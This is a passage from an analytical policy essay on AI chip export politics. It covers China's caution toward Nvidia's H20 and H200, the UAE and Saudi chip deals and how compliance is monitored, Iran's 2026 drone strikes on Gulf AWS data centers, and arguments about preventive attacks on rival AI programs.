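Suppose foreign chips would give a country 100 units of new compute a year, while its own industry can supply 60. If the country buys only domestic chips, the extra orders help its chipmakers reach 90 units from the second year on. If it buys foreign chips, domestic capacity stays at 60, and with probability q the foreign supplier cuts the country off for good after the first year.

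The country loses 40 units in the first year if it refuses foreign chips. In each later year it can expect 90 units, compared with 100 − 40q if it had bought them, where q is the chance of a cutoff. Refusing therefore gains it 40q − 10 units a year after the first. If the chance of a cutoff is one in two, the gain is 10 units a year, and the country makes up its first-year loss after four more years. If the chance is three in four, it takes two more years. If the chance is one in four or less, the country never makes up the loss.

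Washington gave Beijing good reason to think that q was high. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them in July, offered a better chip in December and tightened its rules again in November 2026. By Liu and Wen's reasoning about trade barriers, a partly closed market also benefits a rising power, because a rival has less to gain from threatening to disrupt trade when there is little of it.

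The example assumes that a lack of orders holds Chinese chipmakers back. If they can already sell everything their factories produce, imports don't reduce their sales, and refusing foreign chips only leaves the country with less compute. The Council on Foreign Relations article's estimate of how little China's factories can supply suggests that production is the limit. In that case, the sensible policy would be to reserve some customers for domestic chips and let the others buy imports. Beijing did something like this with its quotas and case-by-case approvals, but it let in far fewer chips than the argument would justify.

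The extra caution could have been a bargaining tactic. According to the forum post, some experts thought China had barred the H20 to get something better. Four months after the 15 percent deal, China was offered the H200, but it then held back on that chip as well. If it was hoping for Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced generation, it had failed by November 2026, when Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

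Fear of backdoors is another possible motive, though outsiders can't easily assess it. The plan to keep most of the H200s in Hong Kong weakens this explanation, because a compromised chip there could still expose a Chinese company's models and data, even if it would be farther from mainland networks. Keeping foreign chips out of mainland data centers makes more sense as a way to reserve those sites for Huawei.

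### Bargaining, lobbying or dependence

If the two governments were bargaining over a shift in the balance of power, the United States should have demanded something valuable for chips that strengthen a rival. It did get minerals in July 2025, if Lutnick's account is right. But the only visible return for the H200 was a share of Nvidia's revenue, and even $13.5 billion would be very little compensation for a lasting military disadvantage. Either American officials did not expect the H200 to shift the balance of power much, or other considerations mattered more to them.

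Nvidia's lobbying may help explain the approval of H200 chip sales to China. An Associated Press report carried by NewsNation described the approval as a sign of Jensen Huang's growing influence and his closeness to Trump. Nvidia had strong reasons to lobby. Huang told investors that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

Huang's departure offers a rough test of the lobbying explanation. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 over allegations of an affair with a Chinese spy, though Beijing denied that the woman was a spy (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Washington tightened its chip rules four days later, but the timing is weak evidence that his lobbying had held them back. Officials could hardly have written the rules in four days, and Kessler had told Congress in July that more were coming. The scandal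 also made it politically awkward to look generous to China. Washington kept licensing the H200 after Huang left, so his friendship with Trump can't have been the only thing keeping the sales legal.

The remaining theory is that selling chips keeps China dependent. Engineers who write their software for Nvidia's chips have to redo much of it to switch to Huawei's, and every chip Nvidia sells in China takes revenue from a Chinese competitor. On this view a second-best chip is ideal, because it discourages Chinese alternatives without letting China catch up.

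The American terms of sale don't fit this theory well. A seller who wanted to make a buyer dependent would offer low prices and a reliable supply, but the American government imposed a 25 percent charge, a cap on volume and a separate review of each buyer. American officials also give Chinese officials a reason to refuse the chips when they say publicly that they want China dependent. In December 2025, days after Trump announced the H200 sales, David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip and outfoxing the American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

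It is still unclear whether China can keep refusing to buy the H200. Bessent noted "a paucity of orders" for the chip and thought China's own chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, Beijing's policy will deprive Chinese developers of a great deal of compute before it brings any benefit, and companies like ByteDance will push harder to buy abroad.

Lobbying and trade diplomacy explain most of Washington's policy on older chips. From July 2025 it was willing to allow their sale to China in exchange for magnets, revenue or calmer trade relations. It still denied China the most powerful chips. It did not offer Blackwell on any terms, and in November 2026 it restricted remote access just before a summit at which it might have asked for something in return.

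## Chips for the Gulf in exchange for alignment with Washington

Washington refused to let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China, but on 19 November 2025 it allowed two Gulf companies, G42 in the UAE and the state-backed Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of them. In July 2026 it let the Emirati government and a short list of companies import such chips without a license. The UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to pay for data centers in the United States.

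### The export cap and its withdrawal

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to the Gulf since 2023, because officials feared China would obtain them through intermediaries. A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration announced its AI diffusion rule, which would have extended limits to most of the world. The rule exempted close allies and kept the existing policy of refusing sales to China. Every other country got an allowance. Officials would normally approve license applications until a country had used up its allowance and deny them after that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

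The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the allowance at 790 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores nearly 16,000, so a country could import about 50,000 of them. It could import up to twice as many if it made security commitments to the US government.

Companies could also apply for approval as data center operators. Approval would have given them an allowance outside the national cap. American companies with the broadest approval would have had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and could have put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group of close allies.

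Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply and on the day Trump began his Gulf tour. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The same day, the department warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

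The department withdrew the cap in a press release and promised a replacement rule, but it had not issued one by June 2026 (Rosenbaum and Levitt, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). A month earlier, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had decided that the press release was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The office can't force the department to enforce the cap, so its decision changed little in practice.

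The UAE no longer faced a fixed limit on how many chips it could buy. But the 2023 license requirement for the Gulf remained in force, so the UAE still needed Washington's permission, and Washington could ask for something in return.

### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia agreed to

In March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of G42, visited Washington partly to ask for easier access to Nvidia's chips. During the trip the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The pledge helped its case, according to *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025).

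The size of the pledge is hard to believe. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) puts total Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, a fortieth of the $1.4 trillion pledged.

In May, the United States and the UAE were discussing letting the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centers in the UAE would get the rest. At one point before Trump's trip, American officials had planned to approve only about 100,000 a year.

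Hawkins and colleagues reported that G42 could eventually buy computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what Biden's rule would have allowed. That implies a limit of at least 250,000 under Biden's rule, far above the national cap of 50,000, presumably because G42 could have applied for approval as a data center operator. Biden's rule therefore also offered the Gulf more chips in return for security commitments. Trump's deal raised the limit and added a demand for investment.

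Most of the chips were meant for the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Lennart Heim of RAND estimated that it could hold up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, more than any other major AI project announced by then (Combs, 2025, *UAE chip deal*). Even at 500,000 chips a year, filling it would take five years. OpenAI was to be the first big tenant, with a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

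In exchange, the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) described this as a dollar in the United States for every dollar the UAE spent on the campus, with some of the money going to Stargate's American sites. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to cut its AI ties with China, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026).

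G42 had started to move away from China before any of the announcements of 2025, so Trump's officials can claim only to have extended this shift. Under Biden, G42 promised to divest from Huawei, which allowed Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

The Saudi deal was similar, though fewer of its terms are public. During Trump's visit, Saudi Arabia announced $600 billion of commitments, including large purchases from the American chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Humain has publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment. By November 2025 it was planning to use about 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk's xAI was to be the first customer of a roughly 500-megawatt data center, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*. Washington approved 35,000 chips that month, about 6 percent of what Humain wanted.

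Stargate had some influence on the Gulf programs. The UAE's fund MGX was one of Stargate's first shareholders, and the Abu Dhabi cluster uses the Stargate name. But the UAE's AI ambitions predate Stargate. It appointed a minister for AI and published a national AI strategy in 2017. It had wanted more chips for years, and in 2025 the American president was willing to let it buy them.

### Why the first licenses were slow

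Nearly five months after the May deal, the UAE was still waiting for most of the benefits. investingLive (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would not approve chip exports until the Emiratis had finalized their American investments. The delay frustrated Jensen Huang and David Sacks. The UAE had not broken its $1.4 trillion pledge down into projects, so Lutnick had few specific commitments to enforce.

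The two governments had also left much of the security work for later. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) gave them 30 days to set up a working group. Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* cites a person familiar with the draft deal, who said such a group would settle the security requirements and even which chips counted as advanced. Some American officials thought the deal signed in May was too vague about security for a region with close ties to Beijing.

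Washington issued the first licenses under the deal in the autumn, after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest as much in the United States as the chips were worth. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips but none for G42, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). Further licenses would depend partly on how the Emirati investments progressed.

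| Date | Who could receive chips in the Gulf | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | More than 60,000 chips |
| November 2025 | G42, in the UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent |
| November 2025 | Humain, in Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent |
| July 2026 | The UAE's government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies in the UAE | No limit, and no license needed |

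The Microsoft figure comes from the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), and the November figures come from the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of the 100,000 a year in the draft deal. Based on Heim's estimate of the campus's capacity, they would need roughly 70 megawatts, a little over 1 percent of the planned five gigawatts. GB300s probably use somewhat more power than the B200s he counted, however. In May 2026, a year after the presidents unveiled the campus, the Emirati ambassador said the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived.

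Lutnick's insistence on investment is the best evidence that Washington was bargaining. If he had held back the chips only to protect American security, plans for data centers in the United States would not have changed his mind. The delay also cost Nvidia sales, so the administration was willing to accept that loss to get better terms.

### How Washington checks on the chips

Neither government has published the full conditions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the conditions on his company's licenses "very strict", and people familiar with the licenses for G42 and Humain declined to describe their conditions, according to Hawkins in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*.

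The plan for the Abu Dhabi campus reserves its computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, which must check who their customers are, much as banks do. The Bureau of Industry and Security has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop smugglers from sending American goods elsewhere.

An officer can count the chips in a data center, but the count won't show what someone in another country is running on them. G42 is therefore testing a monitoring system that uses cryptography to track each job on its chips. The system is meant to show American partners in real time who is using the chips, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior official for economic affairs, praised the system but called it voluntary. The embassy, which is not a neutral source,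 gives no results from the trial.

Even a complete record of which account ran which job may not show who controls the account. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic complained about suggest how hard some customers might work to hide who they are. American guidance in May 2026 confirmed that exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, but Chinese companies could still rent compute openly until the November 2026 rules.

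Washington had by then given the UAE much freer access. The Commerce Department sorts countries into groups that determine which exports need a license. The UAE had been in a group that raised concerns about missile technology, and chip exports to that group need a license. The July 2026 rule moved it into a group with NATO countries and other allies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only country in its new group outside the international agreements that coordinate export controls. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group.

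The UAE's terms are close to those of European countries. A German-owned company in Germany can import advanced chips without a license, but a company in the UAE must be on an approved list to do so. The list includes government agencies and the armed forces but leaves out most state-owned companies. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), G42 and Core42 will lose their places on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies or the Commerce Department extends their approval. The rule doesn't specify how G42, which is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, would become American.

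The department expected the change to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year and to save applicants a total of $950 in paperwork. More importantly, officials who distrust G42 can no longer object to each sale. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld there would be no more room for debate within the administration.

The UAE's promises on AI are only part of the reason for this new status. The rule also covers military equipment, satellites and oil technology, and it cites the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also states that Emirati direct investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 figure of $35 billion unless the larger figure includes pledges or other kinds of assets.

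### The objections in Washington and the Huawei argument

Opponents of the deals worried most that China would benefit. Smugglers could move the chips to China, or Chinese developers could use them over the internet. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics were still warning about these risks in July 2026. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever fully separate from its Chinese partners. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails" before any agreement went ahead. Others objected to supplying advanced AI to governments with poor human rights records.

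Another complaint was that the United States was helping to move a strategic industry abroad. The Abu Dhabi campus would have more than half the planned power of Stargate's first seven American sites combined. Biden's rule would have made it much harder for American companies to build on that scale in the UAE, because it limited them to placing 7 percent of their controlled chips there. They would have needed at least 5.7 million such chips worldwide to install the 400,000 that the draft deal gave them for a single year.

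The administration answered that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips, as Sacks put it, and that the UAE would pay for at least as much capacity in the United States. But America's biggest technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers. If the Emirati money only replaces what other investors would have provided, it adds little to American compute.

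Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a different concern in July 2026, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, which she called "the Trump crypto company". Her statement, as Freifeld quoted it, doesn't establish that the purchase affected export policy. If the purchase did affect it, a private interest would explain part of what otherwise looks like a bargain between two governments.

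Sacks's main defense was that refusing to sell would lead Gulf states to buy from Huawei. He said Biden's policy "forced these countries into China's arms", while Trump's "boxes China out of the Middle East". He also argued that China was catching up quickly, so the United States had to sign up partners while American chips were still better.

I find this argument weak for 2025 but more reasonable for later years. According to The Star, Huawei was offering Emirati customers a few thousand of its older chips, plus remote access to better ones in China. It had little success, and some of Trump's officials took the small offer as a sign that Huawei couldn't supply much more. A few thousand old chips would not have filled even a small part of the UAE campus. The tighter policy under Biden also did not push G42 towards Huawei, because G42 promised to divest from Huawei during that period.

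Still, Huawei might have far more to sell by 2030, and a country with data centers built around Nvidia's chips and software would find it expensive to switch. Sacks's argument therefore supports selling chips to the Gulf at some point more than it supports increasing the planned number fivefold in 2025. Some officials thought the United States got too little in return for that increase, particularly on China.

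China does not seem to have reacted officially to the Gulf deals. It had protested against the diffusion rule, but that rule also restricted China itself, whereas the Gulf deals did not stop China from buying anything it could buy before. A protest might also have annoyed the UAE, where China has extensive business ties. Huawei's sales campaign was the closest China came to a response, but Huawei would have looked for customers in the Gulf anyway.

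### The comparison with nuclear supply agreements

The UAE had made a similar bargain with the United States in 2009, when the two countries signed a "123 agreement", named after the section of American law that requires one before companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel. The UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, either of which can produce material for a bomb, and accepted international inspections. American officials called these terms the "gold standard". The UAE Embassy now uses the same phrase for the AI partnership and cites the nuclear agreement as proof that the country can be trusted with sensitive technology.

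A country that supplies nuclear technology usually wants to keep the buyer from turning to a rival supplier or developing the most dangerous parts of the technology on its own. The AI deals clearly fit the first aim. G42 dropped Huawei, Humain promised not to buy from it, and the Emirati ambassador has said of American technology, "We are not hedging."

The AI deals don't fit the second. The UAE gave up uranium enrichment in 2009, but the published terms of the AI deals don't stop Emirati developers from training models as powerful as they like. The UAE also had no advanced chip industry to give up. Washington restricted who could use the chips but put few limits on what the UAE could do with its own share. This again fits Volpe's reasoning about access and restraint.

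Inspection is also weaker for chips than for reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which neither the buyer nor the seller controls, inspects the UAE's reactors. The UAE's own leading AI company runs the monitoring system for chips, and the American officials who check compliance work for a government that wants the sales to continue.

India's 1974 nuclear test shows the risk of a supplier relying on promises. India made the plutonium for the test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation afterwards, but India already had the reactor and the knowledge.

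Installed chips would keep working after a cutoff, so Washington can threaten to withhold only the next generation. Suppose future deliveries are worth 10 units a year to the UAE, and secretly renting compute to a banned Chinese customer would bring in a single payment of 30. If Washington found out, it would stop deliveries for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, all future deliveries are worth 90 today, so the expected loss from cheating exceeds the gain if the chance of getting caught is above one in three. If only three more years of deliveries were left, they would be worth about 24, and the UAE would gain from cheating even if Washington were certain to find out.

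Washington's influence therefore depends on the UAE expecting to need American chips for a long time, and a good Chinese alternative would weaken that influence. In this example, the July 2026 rule gives the UAE more to lose by allowing larger deliveries, but it may also lower the chance of detection because officials no longer review each sale. The 2027 deadline for G42 at least gives Washington a date on which it can refuse to continue.

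The UAE's promise to fund matching capacity in the United States has no close equivalent in a nuclear agreement. A country that buys a reactor doesn't usually promise to build one of the same size for the seller. If the UAE keeps its promise, and the investment wouldn't have happened anyway, American capacity will grow at least as much as Emirati capacity. A large sale would then be less risky for the United States, because its partner could grow without catching up.

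The sale is still risky for the region. Bas and Coe warn that outside suppliers can set off conflicts by suddenly strengthening one local state. Giving the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain equal amounts on the same day was sensible by that standard, but the July 2026 rule favored the UAE. Iran was never going to receive American chips, and after its attacks in 2026 the UAE began planning to spread the Abu Dhabi campus across several sites.

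## Attacks on data centers: Iran's strikes in the Gulf and the debate over preventive attack

The UAE began rethinking its Abu Dhabi campus after Iran attacked data centers that were already in use. The United States and Israel started bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Before dawn the next day, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

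Neither China nor the United States attacked the other's data centers, including Stargate's American sites. Iran's strikes in the Gulf are therefore the closest thing to a real case of a state using force against a rival's computing power. But most of the evidence suggests that Iran was not trying to stop anyone's AI program.

### What Iran hit

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into zones, so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others running. This works well against accidents. If each zone failed independently on one day in a thousand, two particular zones would fail together on only one day in a million. But an enemy can hit several zones at once, and the drones knocked out two of the three in the UAE.

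The outages disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

The disruption lasted much longer than an ordinary outage. On 15 September, six and a half months after the attack, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The whole Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Most customers had moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. AWS promised to replace what it had lost but gave no date.

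On 31 March Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, threatened 18 American companies. It then claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon data center in Bahrain, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at the Amazon site, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026).

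| Date in 2026 | Target | Who reported the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two AWS sites in the UAE | AWS, which said drones had "directly struck" both |
| 1 March | An AWS site in Bahrain | AWS, which said a drone had landed nearby |
| 1 April | An AWS site in Bahrain | Bahrain's interior ministry and the IRGC |
| Claimed on 2 April | An Oracle site in Dubai | The IRGC |
| Claimed on 21 July | An AWS site in Bahrain | The IRGC |

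The July claim is the most doubtful. The IRGC said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain, but neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials confirmed an attack at the time, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). AWS's public status page couldn't show whether the attack had happened, because the Bahrain region had already been offline for months.

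Iran also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location was not public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Cornwell and colleagues. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

### Retaliation, coercion or prevention

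The AWS sites were poor targets for a preventive attack. They were part of general-purpose cloud regions that Amazon had opened in 2019 and 2022, and they served banks and shops. Destroying them did little to keep the Gulf states from getting advanced AI later.

The Abu Dhabi campus would have been a much better target for a preventive attack. Satellite images from November 2025 showed two partly built data centers there, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Iran had a map of the site and attacked the nearby air base during the war, but it does not seem to have hit the campus. Iran attacked data centers that its enemies could use immediately and only threatened the one that might matter most in a few years, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a preventive attacker.

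The timing also suggests retaliation. Iran first struck a data center more than nine months after the campus was unveiled in May 2025, and one day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) describes Iran's attacks on the Gulf states as retaliation for those strikes. A government using a war as cover for a preventive attack it had long wanted would presumably choose the target it feared most.

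In Debs and Monteiro's model, the losses a war would bring deter a potential attacker. Iran was already suffering most of those losses by 1 March, so hitting a data center added little to them. The strikes therefore show that a state at war may attack data centers, but not that a state at peace would start a war over one.

The semi-official Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because of its role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The IRGC likewise said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. In July it gave a different reason, retaliation for an American strike on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant in southwestern Iran. Governments at war often invent or improve their reasons afterwards, and Iran may have done so for the first Bahrain strike. According to AWS, the drone landed near the building, so it may have missed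 its target or had a different one.

The claim of military use has some basis. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence functions, according to Fortune. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the war. It cites reports that American forces used Claude to identify targets, but they don't show that any of this work ran in the buildings Iran hit. AWS has data centers on several continents, and the American military did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

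Even if the data centers held military data, an attack on them would be ordinary warfare, like bombing a fuel depot. It would weaken the enemy in the current war rather than keep the enemy from becoming stronger later.

Coercion was probably a motive as well. The Gulf states hosted American forces and wanted investors to see them as safe, so attacks on well-known American companies could give them a reason to press Washington to stop the war. Karl Mueller of RAND had noted in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by specialists, that a state might attack AI targets in a war that had other causes, either to coerce its enemy or to weaken the enemy's military or economy. He gave the example of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan.

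The evidence is more mixed for G42, the Emirati company leading the campus. Responsible Statecraft reports that it was one of only two companies from outside the United States on an IRGC target list, and attributes its inclusion to its decision to side with Washington over China. Iran had some reason to fear what G42 was building, since American chips could open the kind of regional gap that Bas and Coe think can lead to war. But the list also included American companies that Iran accused of helping the war effort, and listing a company is a much smaller step than attacking it.

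American attacks on Iran's nuclear program fit the idea of prevention much better. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Trump said the objective was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and end the nuclear threat. He justified the attack by what Iran might build, while the IRGC cited what the American military was already doing as its reason for attacking Amazon. The Darkhovin power plant was also unfinished when the United States struck it in 2026, but a country at war might bomb a power plant to put pressure on the enemy.

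### How the Gulf changed its plans

Although Iran was probably not trying to stop the Abu Dhabi campus, its attacks made the campus harder to build. Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first missile and drone attacks, according to Cornwell and colleagues, who spoke to six people familiar with the matter. The original plan was for a single campus of about 26 square kilometers. By September 2026 the UAE was likely to spread most of the five gigawatts of capacity across the country and was considering putting some facilities underground. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might be stored inside mountains in the north and northeast.

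The first phase is to stay where it is, with some added protection. Officials are planning for interceptors against drones and missiles, and for equipment to jam their electronics. They may also use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Cornwell and colleagues could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project.

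Spreading data centers across many sites limits the damage one raid can do. Disabling the power supply of a single five-gigawatt campus would shut down all of it. If the same capacity were split among ten half-gigawatt sites, losing two would leave four gigawatts running. But the builder would need to duplicate equipment and guards, and it would be harder to use all the chips together to train one model.

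Air defenses are a limited deterrent because drones are cheap compared with data centers. Mueller points out that lowering an attack's chance of success does little to discourage it if the attack costs almost nothing. Epoch AI expects the first two buildings of Stargate UAE to cost $7.6 billion. A $5 million drone raid with a 10 percent chance of destroying a tenth of that investment would do $76 million in damage on average, about 15 times what it cost. If better defenses cut the chance of success to 1 percent, the average damage would be $7.6 million, still more than the cost of the raid. An attacker with so little to lose on the raid itself will hold back only if it fears retaliation, and Iran had less reason to fear it because it was already under attack.

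The war has not ended the Gulf's building plans. State-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect their workers, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. In Saudi Arabia, Humain was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centers and said its plans for more than six gigawatts were on schedule. The Emirati and Saudi governments still want AI to reduce their dependence on oil and gas.

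Persuading foreign tenants may be harder. OpenAI was supposed to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had not signed a lease by mid-September 2026, and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The newspaper presented this as part of the war's damage to the Gulf's ambitions. Around the same time, OpenAI told Cornwell and colleagues that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE.

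The war may not be the only reason for the delay, since a tenant can also hold out for a lower price. OpenAI was clearly still interested in the country, and by early November it had signed several other agreements in Abu Dhabi, covering energy, investment and government services. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). OpenAI can sell its models to Emirati ministries and accept Emirati investment without putting its own computing work within range of Iranian drones.

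It is too early to say how much Iran's attacks delayed Stargate UAE. On 18 November, Epoch AI still listed no working chips there, but expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating around 1 December and the full gigawatt in January 2028. Those dates are rough because its latest satellite image was a year old and predated the war.

### Would a great power attack a rival's data centers?

Well before Iran's strikes, some writers had argued that states would attack AI programs for preventive reasons. The best-known version of the argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks on model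 training and, if those failed, bomb the data centers. Knowing this, each state should hesitate to try. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because a nuclear attacker risks losing its cities whatever it gains, while a state that bids for AI dominance mainly risks losing the project. Debs and Monteiro's model implies that the threat of losing the project deters a state only if its rival is very likely to detect the project in time. It is hard to tell from outside what a data center's chips are doing.

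The American AI industry would also be hard to disable. Destroying all 13 large American sites listed in Epoch AI's database in late 2025 would have removed only about a fifth of the country's AI compute. Such an attack could still have ruined a particular training run, since developers concentrate their largest runs in a few places. Sabotage that stopped one run would delay the victim by some months, and the victim would guard the next run more closely.

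*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies theories of preventive war to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks. It examines three scenarios and concludes that preventive war is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to start such a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

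A state that already has AGI may be more willing to attack a rival's program than a state that is behind. The state that is behind has more to fear, but it knows less about the threat. Suppose a state would lose 50 units if its rival obtained AGI, and 20 units in a war to prevent this. A state that has never seen AGI might give the rival's program a 30 percent chance of success. Its expected loss from waiting is then 15 units, so it doesn't attack. A state that already has AGI knows that AGI can be built and may recognize how close the rival is. If it puts the chance at 60 percent, its expected loss is 30 units and war looks worthwhile. AGI might also help it fight, which would reduce its losses in a war.

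An obvious historical objection is that Truman did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. That case is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's argument, since they claim only that one kind of war is more likely than the other, and that both are unlikely. Their conclusion is also compatible with much of what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect, because a covert cyberattack on a training run is closer to Schram's hassling than to war. Governments could do a good deal of this hassling without outsiders finding out.

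### Nuclear weapons and the size of the shift

James Fearon, whose account of commitment problems underlies much of this theory, doubts that AGI would shift power between nuclear states enough to justify an attack. In his paper in the RAND collection, he argues that a country with AGI still could not safely invade one that can destroy its cities. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AI-driven economic growth would not change this, because far richer countries already cannot use their wealth to conquer it.

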